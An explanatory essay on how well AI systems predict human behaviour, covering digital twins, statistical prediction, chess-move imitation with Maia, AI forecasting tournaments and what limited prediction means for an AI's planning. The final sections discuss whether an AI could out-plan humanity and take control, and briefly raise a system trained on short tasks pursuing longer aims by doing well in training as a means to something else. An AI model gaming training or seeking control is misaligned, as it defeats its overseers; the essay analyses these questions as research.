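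With a very large number of extra twins, the proportional reduction in sample size approaches ρ². At the average correlation of 0.197 in the 19 new studies, a survey that needed 1,000 people would still need about 960, a reduction of about 4%. At the correlation of 0.59 for German households, the same survey could need only about 650. These are best cases, because researchers also have to estimate the correlation from limited data.

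Wang and colleagues tested whether twins could predict who would answer higher or lower than others in the same experimental group, using 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500 and twins that ran on GPT-4.1-mini. In one experiment, which presented the same choice in two different ways, the treatment effect was 0.76 standard deviations for people and 0.94 for twins, but the correlation between twins' and people's answers within each group was 0.003. The twins came fairly close to the average effect but could barely predict how individuals differed. In another experiment, the correlation was 0.26, the highest of the 12, but the twins' treatment effect was in the opposite direction from people's.

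Replacing even 10% of respondents would require a correlation of about 0.32 (√0.1), which none of the 12 experiments reached. Newer models did only a little better on a study of how Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them, where political affiliation should help. GPT-5.4 had the highest average correlation, at 0.22. The largest saving with any model was 6.9%, even with a weighting estimated from the full human sample.

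Correcting the models' estimates with people's real answers reduced their average errors. With 500 respondents, the average error of GPT-5.4's estimates in the partisan study fell from 26 points to 4, but most of that improvement came from asking people. Good forecasts of effects, such as Vivalt's, can help researchers decide which experiments to run, even if they can't replace the participants.

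### Forecasts made before the result

Simulations of past elections are weak evidence that language models can predict future ones. In *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026), some groups of simulated Czech voters matched the result of the 2021 election about as closely as late polls had. The models came out years after the election, so their training data may have included the result. Simulations can still be inaccurate when the training data may include the result. In *Human Preferences in Large Language Model Latent Space* (2025), simulated voters in Germany's 2021 election leaned too far towards centre-left and liberal parties.

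A television station used AI to help forecast Florida's 2026 race for governor. On Election Day, its political editor said on air that Byron Donalds would probably win by about 48% to 47%. According to FOX 13's *Polling after the 2026 midterms*, the model's most likely margin was 1.1 points. Donalds won by 1.3 points. The final polls had put him ahead by four to five. The forecast used polls and the station's own turnout calculations, so it doesn't show what a language model could predict alone, and one close result could be luck.

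Imam's metro forecast will be a cleaner test. He fixed the prediction and the scoring rule before the closure and published a digital fingerprint of them so that any later change could be detected. The closure had not yet happened when the paper appeared in November 2026.

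## Whether a system must be more capable than people to predict them

Decision trees, which can't hold a conversation, predicted Americans' survey answers almost as well as digital twins that ran on Claude Opus 5.5. The American psychologist Paul Meehl reported the same pattern in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of making a forecast from a person's file. A clinician reads the file and forms a judgement. A formula takes a few items, such as a prisoner's age and number of earlier convictions, and adds them up with fixed weights. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both methods on outcomes such as reoffending after parole, success in training and recovery from mental illness. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better.

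William Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), using 136 studies of health and behaviour. The formula was clearly more accurate in nearly half of the studies and about equal in most of the rest, while the clinicians were clearly more accurate in eight. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate, so if clinicians predicted correctly for 60 patients in 100, a formula with that advantage would predict correctly for 66. The formulas were still more accurate when the clinicians were experienced, and clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview.

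These formulas involve no understanding of prisons or illness. Their advantage is that the same facts always produce the same answer, whereas one vivid detail in an interview can sway a clinician. But people chose which facts to include and used past cases to set the weights, so part of the formulas' ability comes from those people.

Meehl also described how a formula can fail. Suppose it gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema on Friday because he nearly always goes. If he broke his leg on Thursday, anyone who knows this can make a better forecast. No researcher will have recorded enough professors with broken legs to include that fact in the formula, so the forecaster needs general knowledge to see that the injury will probably keep him at home. Clinicians have that kind of knowledge and still rarely beat the formulas. Either such facts are rare, or clinicians often think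 they have found one when they haven't.

### Friends, spouses and Facebook Likes

Clinicians often barely know the people they assess. Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, instead compared a computer model with people's friends and families. Volunteers answered 100 questions about their own personality, and the model predicted their scores from the pages they had "liked" on Facebook. Friends and relatives answered a ten-question version about the volunteer. The model's predictions correlated at 0.56 with the volunteers' own scores, compared with 0.49 for Facebook friends' ratings.

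Neither figure is high. If scores on a trait follow a bell curve, a judge with a correlation of 0.56 would correctly pick the higher scorer of two random volunteers about 69% of the time, and a judge with 0.49 about 66%. According to the University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection*, the model needed 10 Likes to be more accurate than a work colleague, 70 for a friend, 150 for a parent or sibling and 300 for a spouse. An average user had about 227.

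The model had an advantage because it had learned from other volunteers how Likes relate to scores on this questionnaire, while the friends had no such practice. The volunteers' descriptions of themselves could also be wrong where their friends were right, so the researchers checked both sets of judgements against substance use, political attitudes and physical health. The model's judgements matched these better than the friends' did, and for some outcomes better than the volunteers' own. But Likes can reveal politics directly. Liking *The Daily Show*, an American satirical news programme, was one sign of a "liberal and artistic" personality.

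### Predicting the human move

Chess allows a stricter test, because it involves actual decisions and websites record every one of them. Most chess programs look for the move most likely to win. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes Maia, a program that looks for the move a person would play. Maia uses the design of AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, but it learns from games between people on the website Lichess. It predicts the next move in a game, and training then adjusts it to give more probability to the move the person made, even if that move was a blunder.

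The researchers trained nine versions of Maia, each on 12 million chess games between players with similar ratings, from about 1100 to about 1900. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75% of the time. They then tested Maia and other chess programs on real positions, leaving out opening moves and moves made in a hurry. The strongest version of Stockfish predicted at most 41% of the moves. Leela, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, reached 46%. Each version of Maia reached between 51% and 53% on the players it predicted best.

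Every version of Maia predicted players in this range of ratings better than every version of Stockfish and Leela did. Players rated about 1900 would score about 99% against players rated about 1100. Yet the version of Maia trained only on players rated about 1100 predicted the 1900-rated players better than engines that no human can beat did.

Skill at chess still helped programs predict human moves. Leela's best accuracy rose from 26% early in its training to 46% as it became stronger, although its training included no human games. People often play good moves, so a program that can find good moves will match many of theirs. The strongest version of Stockfish predicted even weak players better than the other versions did.

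*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) raised the record to 57.1% with Maia-3. On the same test, the original Maia scored 51.6%, the old language model GPT-3.5 scored 53.7%, and the previous best program, Allie, scored 55.9%. When the researchers trained the same design to win instead and built it into Leela, Leela gained more than 100 rating points and beat Stockfish in tournaments. The same design can produce a better imitator or a better player, depending on what developers train it to do.

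### Forty thousand games by one player

Maia-3 makes the same prediction for everyone with the same rating in the same situation, so it predicts for a reference class. To make person-specific predictions, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained Maia further, separately on the games of each of 400 players, in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*. The benefit depended on how many games each player had played.

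| Games by the player | Best general Maia | Maia tuned to the player |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

Tuning on 1,000 games, which contain roughly 30,000 decisions, made the predictions worse, probably because the model learned chance patterns in those games. Tuning on more games improved predictions throughout the game, including in positions the player had never faced before.

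The tuned models could also identify players. The researchers took 100 games by an unnamed player, ran all 400 models on them and chose the model that predicted the most moves. This picked the right player 98% of the time, and 99% when they used only the player's blunders. A small advantage per move is enough. Over 3,000 moves, a model with 55% accuracy gets about 1,650 right and one with 50% accuracy gets about 1,500, while luck typically shifts each total by only about 27. A program can therefore recognise someone almost perfectly from their behaviour and still get more than 40% of their moves wrong.

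Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, extended the method to 47,864 players by describing each player's style with 256 numbers. Accuracy averaged 59.0%, compared with 54.4% for a shared model, and ranged from 45% to 69% across players. The shared model did not receive players' ratings, so part of the gain may come from learning how good each player is. In Rocket League, a video game in which players use cars to play football, the same approach raised accuracy from 53.1% to 56.1%.

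Newer methods need less data. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) presents a version of Maia that learns from a pool of players and then adapts to other individuals. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) reports that this version can adapt with as few as 20 games. The 2026 paper also argues that scoring single moves ignores the natural variation in people's choices.

Even 20 games contain about 600 decisions by the same person under the same rules, whereas Maria may have resigned from two jobs in her life.

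### Using one's own mind as a model

People can predict someone without hundreds of examples. To guess how a friend will take bad news, a person can imagine hearing it and notice their own reaction. AI Impacts calls this empathetic inference and argues that it works because the two brains have a similar structure. It may work better than a chaotic simulation of every neuron in the friend's brain, just as historical averages predict the weather better than a detailed model does far enough ahead. If this is right, an AI structured very differently from a brain would lack people's best method of predicting each other, and simulating their brains would not make up for it.

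But the clinicians and the Facebook friends had human minds, and simple models still predicted people at least as well as they did. Maia's success shows that a program can learn which mistakes people make from a large number of examples. AI Impacts also acknowledges that there may be better rules of thumb than the ones people use. However, human experts didn't predict the same moves in any of these chess studies, so the studies don't show that Maia would predict them better than an experienced coach.

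The argument is stronger for situations with no recorded examples. A colleague who has never seen Maria get an offer to run an office abroad can still imagine being in her position. Language models can draw on what millions of people have written about choices like this, but digital twins captured almost none of people's particular views on questions unlike those in their prompts.

If prediction depends on resemblance, an AI that reasons better than people might be worse at predicting them. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg let Maia search ahead through possible replies, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. Training language models to be helpful and correct also made them worse at predicting the human choices in Psych-201. Twins built on such models were too rational in games for real money.

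Searching ahead does not always make predictions worse, however. Allie, which also learned from human games, scored 55.9% with search and 55.7% without it. Monroe and colleagues also cite earlier work that adapted search to predict human moves slightly better. Search seems to hurt when a system treats the best move as its forecast. A forecaster who works out the best move can also consider whether this player is likely to find it.

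### Predicting someone stronger

In chess, being able to find the best move helps most in predicting players who usually find it themselves. McIlroy-Young and colleagues did not get the same gains when they tuned Maia to grandmasters. They suggest that the strongest players choose nearly optimal moves, which ordinary engines are designed to find.

A forecaster can also combine an engine with a model of human play. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) describes a program, Matilda, that does this to predict the moves of very strong players.

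Hanna (2026), in *Amadeus*, tested whether models of eight elite chess players, including Magnus Carlsen, could predict how the players play one another. Each model learned only from its player's games against people outside the group. The models then played thousands of games, which Hanna compared with 1,609 real games between the eight players. One method brought the results closer to the real ones, while another improved the choice of openings more. With the second method, of all 40,320 ways to assign the models to the players, the correct one gave the closest match for openings. These are aggregate predictions about pairs of players, not predictions of single moves. The models also needed help from a stronger player, the chess engine Stockfish, which Hanna used to make weak moves less likely. A move that lost the equivalent of a pawn became about seven times less likely relative to the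 best candidate.

A weaker observer can sometimes predict the outcome of a contest much better than the steps towards it. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns about AI far more capable than people, uses the chess program Stockfish 17 as an example. A human who plays Stockfish cannot predict its moves but can be confident that it will win. No player can work out everything that follows from the rules of chess, but Stockfish knows more of it than a person does, so a human surprised by one of its moves should suspect that they have missed something, not that Stockfish has made a mistake. The page argues that smarter AIs will likewise be harder to predict in detail, though it will be easier to predict that they reach their goals.

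The site says that predicting Stockfish's moves would require being at least as good at chess. This is true of predicting every move, because anyone who could do that could play the same moves and be just as strong, but a weaker player can still predict some of them. In 42% of positions from human games, the Maia trained on the weakest players chose the same move as the strongest Stockfish tested. The Maia trained on the strongest players did so in 46%. If a forecaster had an independent 46% chance of predicting each move, it would get all of Stockfish's moves right in a 40-move game about once in 30 trillion games.

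A forecaster with no skill at chess can predict the winner of a chess game if one player is much stronger and there is a record of past results. If the players are equally good, the winner is as hard to predict as a coin toss. The forecaster must also know what the stronger player is trying to achieve, which the rules of chess specify. If Maria has firmly decided to leave her job, her manager can expect her to find another one without knowing which, because she will work around obstacles such as a rejected application. But he is trying to predict whether she has decided to leave.

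### Data, human error and general intelligence

The chess results show roughly how much each ability contributes to prediction. Leela's accuracy at predicting human moves rose from 26% to 46% as it learned to play well. Maia learned from human games, including the mistakes, and exceeded 50%. Training on thousands of games by one person added another four or five percentage points. A forecaster therefore needs to understand the game, but beyond a certain level it gains more from learning the mistakes people make, and this person's in particular, than from playing better.

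General intelligence matters more when the situation is new, as with the professor's broken leg. GPT-4 was far better than GPT-3.5 at forecasting the results of an experiment on emotions and gender, and larger models did better on new kinds of psychology experiments. But general intelligence cannot replace missing information about a person. Given similar interviews, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted people's survey answers about as well as the much weaker GPT-4o.

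An AI could therefore be a worse engineer than Maria and still predict her resignation better than her colleagues can, if it had her work history and good records of thousands of people who had stayed or left. It would have more trouble predicting how she would solve an engineering problem it cannot solve.

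## Forecasting single political and social events

Whether a government will pass a certain law this year is a question about one event. The rate at which bills usually pass helps somewhat, but the result may depend on a party leader and three undecided legislators, and four people's choices don't average out the way 10,000 voters' choices do. Still, the question is much narrower than how someone's life will turn out, because the forecaster only needs to predict how those four people will act on one occasion. Some questions about single events, such as whether a president will veto a bill, are predictions about one person.

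Forecasting tournaments ask many questions about single events, decide in advance how each one will be settled, and score every entrant's probabilities afterwards. Epoch AI, a research organisation, points out that an AI can't have learned the answers in training if nobody knows them yet. An AI simulating a past election may already have learned the result.

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected testable predictions from political experts and reported in 2005 that they had done barely better than chimpanzees throwing darts. Tetlock later identified a small group of people who forecast much better than others, and called them *superforecasters*. Researchers now measure AI forecasts against theirs.

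### Seventy per cent, a hundred times

A common measure of accuracy on yes-or-no questions is the *Brier score*. If a forecaster gives an event the probability p, the score for that question is

(p − o)²

where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster's overall score is the average across all questions. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of 100 events, and 70 of them happen. The forecasts for those 70 each score (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, and the other 30 each score 0.7², or 0.49, so the average is 0.21. Saying 100% every time would have scored 0.30. If no available information could separate the events that happened from the ones that didn't, 0.21 is the best score anyone could expect. A government department dealing with all 100 events can be about 95% sure that between 61 and 79 of them will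 happen, but a minister who cares about only one of them still faces a 30% chance that it won't happen.

A better-informed forecaster might divide the same events into 50 with a 90% chance and 50 with a 50% chance. Both forecasters are calibrated, but the second scores 0.17.

Luck also affects the scores. If each of the 100 events really has a 70% chance, an overconfident forecaster who always says 80% still has about an 11% chance of beating one who always says 70%. Luck matters more if the events share a cause. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of math problems, by the end of the year, and it did. These underestimates may all be one mistake, since AI's abilities tend to improve together.

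### Superforecasters from 2024

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, a continuous test of AI systems. Half of its questions are *dataset questions*, which a program generates from records such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are *market questions*, which come from forecasting sites and prediction markets.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported in October 2025 that the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). It projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. By July 2026 the gap had almost closed, and the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* named systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from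 the superforecasters'.

Cassi's system, the highest-ranked of these, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters out what is old or irrelevant. Several language models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and gives a final probability. If the system were as accurate as superforecasters, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear 41% of the time. The figure was 14–16% for the other companies' systems. These results are compatible with equal accuracy or with a modest difference that the test was too small to detect.

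ForecastBench now reports accuracy as 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. Harford reports that superforecasters score 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. A calibrated forecaster who always gave the likelier answer about 89% would score 68.9 and be wrong on about one question in nine. To match ordinary people's score, the forecaster would give it about 83% and be wrong on about one in six. These scores make political events look more predictable than they are, because many of the questions are easy. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that on half of the market questions, the market price was already within five percentage points of 0% or 100%.

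A larger weakness of the comparison is that the humans and the AI systems answered different questions. Thirty-nine superforecasters made one set of forecasts in July 2024, and the AI entrants have been answering new questions since. To adjust for the difficulty of market questions, ForecastBench subtracts the squared error of the market price from the forecaster's. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that had an answer by August 2026, the superforecasters had a squared error of 0.083 and the market 0.100, so the superforecasters beat the market by 0.017. Cassi beat the market by 0.022 on later questions.

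This adjustment assumes that the market was equally hard to beat in both periods. Forecasting companies now trade on these markets with AI. If that has made prices more accurate, Cassi's margin was harder to achieve than the superforecasters', and the comparison understates how good the AI is.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that the comparison instead understates how well humans can forecast. The company, which sells superforecasters' predictions, says that the 39 people worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. It cites experiments in which teams consistently beat individuals. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age. It planned to collect new ones in autumn 2026.

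### An open contest and a professional team

The Metaculus Cup avoids this problem because people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. In the summer 2026 Cup, AI systems came first, second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times. It was the first time an AI had won. The questions included whether an American state or EU country would restrict building data centres, and what the price of Brent crude oil would be. The winning system belonged to Jeffrey Liang, a Texan who estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

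The Cup shows that an AI can beat the people who choose to enter, but those people may not include the world's best forecasters. Metaculus (2026), the forecasting website that runs the Cup, invites beginners as well as experienced forecasters. The scoring also rewards staying close to the right answer for longer, which suits a program that can update its forecasts day and night. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) describes the Cup as closer to an exhibition than a strict head-to-head contest, even though he works with Preseen, a company that enters it.

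Metaculus runs a stricter comparison in its FutureEval tournaments. One team has ten professional forecasters chosen for their records on the site. The other has the ten AI systems, or bots, that did best on a separate set of questions. Metaculus combines each team's forecasts into one before scoring. In the spring 2026 season, the professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it. The bots had an hour and a half and could not see the professionals' answers.

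On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(b/h), where b is the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome and h is the probability the professionals gave to it. A negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score for each season so far. The last column below converts each average into the probability the bots would have given to an outcome that the professionals had given 70%.

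| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent of the professionals' 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The professionals' 0.26-point lead in the latest season is tiny compared with the variation in scores between questions. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 94% of the time. The 20-point lead a year earlier was far too large to be luck.

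Individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer season, down from nine in the spring. Choosing good bots mattered more than having many, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

The Cup and FutureEval set AI against different opponents, so an AI could win the first in the same summer that a team of professionals narrowly led a team of bots in the second. Liang's system had to beat whoever entered, while the FutureEval bots faced ten people whom Metaculus had selected for their accuracy and who could correct one another's mistakes. Of the three tests, FutureEval best shows how AI compares with very good human forecasters today, because both sides answer the same new questions. But the professionals answered only 99 scored questions in the spring, too few to detect a small difference.

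### Numbers and decisions

AI systems caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench's dataset questions first, in May 2026. This makes sense because a program can quickly look up, for example, how often a share price has risen by 5% in a month. By July, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary list that counts only these questions. On market questions, which more often concern unusual events, Cassi's system was the only named one that ranked above the superforecasters.

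But the two types overlap. Good Judgment points out that the market questions include whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record and whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo. A forecaster can use historical statistics for both.

The FutureEval results only weakly support the idea that AI is better at numerical questions. In the spring season, covered in Wilson (2026), *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, the bots led the pros by 3.5 points on numerical questions but trailed by 2.5 on yes-or-no questions and by 5.0 on multiple-choice questions, of which there were only nine. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed on all three types and did worse on numerical questions than on yes-or-no questions.

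None of these tournaments reports a separate score for questions that depend on one leader's decision. The closest evidence is about the small Federal Reserve committee that sets American interest rates. The *Financial Times* compared how well an AI system, market prices and superforecasters predicted the committee's decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment's summary, the AI only matched the market, and its written explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market prices. The newspaper concluded that the system could not yet judge where the market was wrong.

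Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, they held to a 100% chance of a rate cut, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI's forecast dipped below 90% for a time. The committee cut rates, but one success is weak evidence on its own. A forecaster who gives 100% when the market is at 92% improves on the market's Brier score by 0.006 if the cut happens, and does worse by 0.154 if it doesn't. That forecaster would have to be right 24 times for every mistake to match the market. With eight scheduled decisions a year, testing this would take about three years.

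Decisions by public figures are often easier to predict than private ones because institutions announce them or prepare for them. De Neufville describes how Preseen's AI monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel schedule to answer a Cup question. This prediction about a specific person is useful, but it relies on the Pope's staff publishing his plans. Maria is more likely to hide her plans, and no website reports on them.

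### From sixty days to several years

Political predictions get less accurate the further ahead they are made. Most legislators have said how they will vote by the week before, but a forecaster working a year ahead can't be sure that the party leader who controls the timetable will still hold that job.

In research from 2015 described by the Hindustan Times, Barbara Mellers and colleagues, including Tetlock, measured how well forecasters could distinguish events that would happen from events that wouldn't. Superforecasters did this as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead. They could therefore forecast about eight months further ahead with the same accuracy, but their accuracy still fell over time. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the accuracy of the experts in his earlier research had declined towards chance by about five years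 out.

Most evidence about AI forecasting covers much shorter periods. The Cup lasts about four months, and the FutureEval questions also have to resolve within a few months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people are still better than AI at forecasting years ahead, but good AI forecasters have not existed long enough to test this.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked two commercial systems whether the rate of respiratory infections such as colds in the United States would fall by half by 2040. One system read 212 sources in five minutes and gave a probability of 7%. The other gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The close agreement suggests that the systems reason about the question much as a skilled person does. All three forecasts could still be wrong, since they may rely on the same assumptions about how slowly medicine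 advances. Nobody can check them before 2040.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* suggests that a faster test would be to remove everything an AI knows about recent decades and then ask it to forecast them. Developers already do something similar over shorter periods by giving their systems only old data. They can run the same system on the same past questions hundreds of times with different instructions, which a person who remembers what happened couldn't honestly do. However, some knowledge of the outcomes may remain in the model, which would make it look better at forecasting than it is.

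### Beating the market

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 36 cents implies a probability of about 36%. The price combines the judgement of everyone who has bet. A forecaster who is reliably more accurate than the price must know something the traders missed or weigh the same evidence better.

A system can match the market price without forecasting anything, by copying it. ForecastBench gives entrants a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices. Dominus calculated that anyone who submitted the price unchanged would score 70.9 on market questions. The institute's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price, hardly better than always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it, which is still lower than the score for copying it.

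Of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market price they had seen. Cassi's system and the superforecasters did better than the market price, but with so many entries, one or two could look this good by luck. After a correction for the number of tests, no entry did significantly better than the market.

Dominus thinks the superforecasters and Cassi should be examined separately, without the correction, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, whose reputation came from earlier tournaments, but less convincing for Cassi, which the Forecasting Research Institute singled out for scoring so well on much the same questions.

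Trading profits are another kind of evidence. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that a co-founder of Preseen used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. This is impressive, but people noticed it because it was so extreme. Someone who kept staking everything on fair bets would get from $35 to $1.9 million about once in 54,000 attempts. Millions of Americans use Kalshi and its rival Polymarket, so if enough of them bet this way, a few dozen would succeed by luck. A long record of separate bets would be much better evidence of skill than the final sum. FutureSearch, whose AI came fifth in the Cup, gained 6% on a $100,000 portfolio between June and September.

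A forecaster can beat the market and still be quite uncertain about what will happen. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a bill passes sells for 60 cents, implying a 60% chance, and a better forecaster correctly puts the chance at 65%. Buying the contract gives an expected profit of 8%, which is excellent if the forecaster can repeat it every few weeks. But the expected Brier score improves only from 0.230 to 0.2275, and the bill still has a 35% chance of failing.

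### A limit or a point on the way

These results give no reason to think that AI will stop improving once it matches superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute treats their accuracy as a reference point that AI may exceed. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. De Neufville notes that AI systems still can't read some web pages that people can, and that fixing such problems should make their forecasts more accurate.

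We can't tell from the latest scores whether progress is slowing. The bots gained 19 points on the professionals between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, but only one more by the summer, a change that could easily be due to chance. The professionals' performance can also change, because they can use AI for their own research.

If many systems with different methods stop improving at the same score, they may be predicting as well as their information allows. They may also have stalled because most of them run on the same few language models and share those models' mistakes. Adding new data, such as the specialised datasets Mantic gives its AI, could test whether missing information was part of the limit.

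When a decision rests with a few people, some of the most useful information for forecasting it is private. A party leader who has decided to abandon a bill knows more about its chances than someone who has read every news report about it, and her closest advisers may too. A limit on the accuracy of forecasts made from public sources would therefore not apply to an AI that could read her messages or talk to her.

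## What limited prediction means for planning with AI

A plan's success depends on how other people respond to the planner's actions, so a prediction error that would barely lower a forecaster's score can ruin a plan. Many people who fear that an AI could take control from humanity expect it to out-plan every person and government. Whether it could depends on how far ahead it would have to predict and what it could do when a prediction fails.

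### Doctors, mayors and chief executives

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that superior intelligence would help an AI far more with short-term goals than with long-term ones. They call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a program that has to pass certain tests. A company's ten-year strategy is long-term, because nobody can assess it with confidence until the company has carried it out.

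Barak and Edelman's argument is mainly about forecasting. Better data and cleverer analysis improve weather forecasts for the next few days, but not for a particular day next year. They expect the same of businesses and countries, where chaos and the number of people involved eventually leave every forecaster relying on rules of thumb. Someone of moderate ability can use these too, so a genius has less of an advantage in such forecasts.

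They support this with scores from Swedish army entrance tests, which Dal Bó and colleagues had matched with men's occupations.

| Occupation | Average test score (standard deviations above the mean) | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Political scientists | 0.9 | 513 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
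| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

The leaders generally scored lower than the professionals but earned more. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean.

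Barak and Edelman therefore expect an AI engineer to be much more useful than an AI chief executive. An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to win market share. A human boss can then check whether it does. An AI chief executive might follow a strategy that it could justify only by listing countless moves and countermoves, like a queen sacrifice in chess. Barak and Edelman doubt that such strategies work in a world much less predictable than chess, or that a company's board would trust them blindly. They conclude that even an AI with long-term goals would have no insurmountable advantage over people helped by AIs with short-term goals.

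### What a smaller advantage is worth

AI Impacts agrees that extra intelligence brings smaller gains where chaos limits prediction, but rejects the conclusion about humans and their AI helpers. The argument is a reason to think the gap in skill is smaller than one might expect, but not to think it is close to zero. Finding good rules of thumb and knowing when to use them is difficult, and people are also bad at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable.

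The Swedish scores are weak evidence because companies also choose leaders for other qualities, such as charisma. Suppose a company picks the best of 1,000 candidates on the sum of ten unrelated and equally important qualities, one of which is intelligence. The winner will typically be only about one standard deviation above average in intelligence, even though more of it would help as much as more of any other quality. A chief executive's score is therefore little guide to how much a far more intelligent one would achieve. The sorting of occupations is also open to dispute. One commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay points out that scientists pursue long-term goals too, such as Richard Hamilton's programme for proving the Poincaré conjecture, which succeeded only when Grigori Perelman completed it.

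Another reader objected that the comparison with weather doesn't hold for wealth and technology. Long-range weather forecasts fall back on averages because the weather keeps returning to the same range of conditions. Economic output and technology have not settled into a fixed range, and whoever accumulates them can keep accumulating more. Suppose two firms start at the same size and neither looks more than a month ahead. One grows by 6% a year and the other by 4%, because the first firm's engineers solve each month's problems slightly better. After 20 years, the first firm will be 46% larger than the second.

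Barak replied that a fairly simple model captures the predictable part of a long-term trend, and that the rest is noise. This is a reasonable defence of his claim about forecasting, but the faster-growing firm needs to be better at engineering rather than at forecasting the trend, and Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel at engineering.

*What 2026 Looks Like*, an early forecast of how AI would develop, was right about most technical matters, including the arrival of chatbots and then of AI agents, but most of its political and cultural predictions failed (Nardo, 2026, *Forecasting alpha is running out*). This is only one forecast, but it is consistent with the view that someone can foresee a technology without foreseeing what people will do about it.

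Relying on humans with AI helpers for defence also assumes that the helpers keep to short-term goals. Barak and Edelman think an AI that writes software and the tests for it wouldn't write a faulty test now, accepting a low score, to get high scores later, because its training rewards each task separately. One reply is that training on short tasks could still produce a system with longer aims, since such a system might do well in training as a means to something else. Similarly, evolution selected people for reproduction, but they ended up wanting many other things. Barak called this an interesting technical question, which the argument about forecasting horizons doesn't resolve.

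### Three causes at a time

Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that there are limits to predicting human affairs but sees no reason to think that people are near them. He cites research by the psychologist Gary Klein suggesting that when people simulate events mentally, they usually handle about three causes and six steps.

Klein describes a professor who forecast how Poland's economy would change as the country gave up socialism. He considered inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange, and was fairly accurate. People with less expertise named only two of these and didn't simulate anything. The professor's main mistake was to expect unemployment to rise faster than it did. It rose more slowly because the government closed fewer unproductive factories than it had promised, and profitable factories kept their unproductive departments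 open. Someone who writes such a model down can add the government's caution to it and try again. Sotala argues that a computer could do this with thousands of causes.

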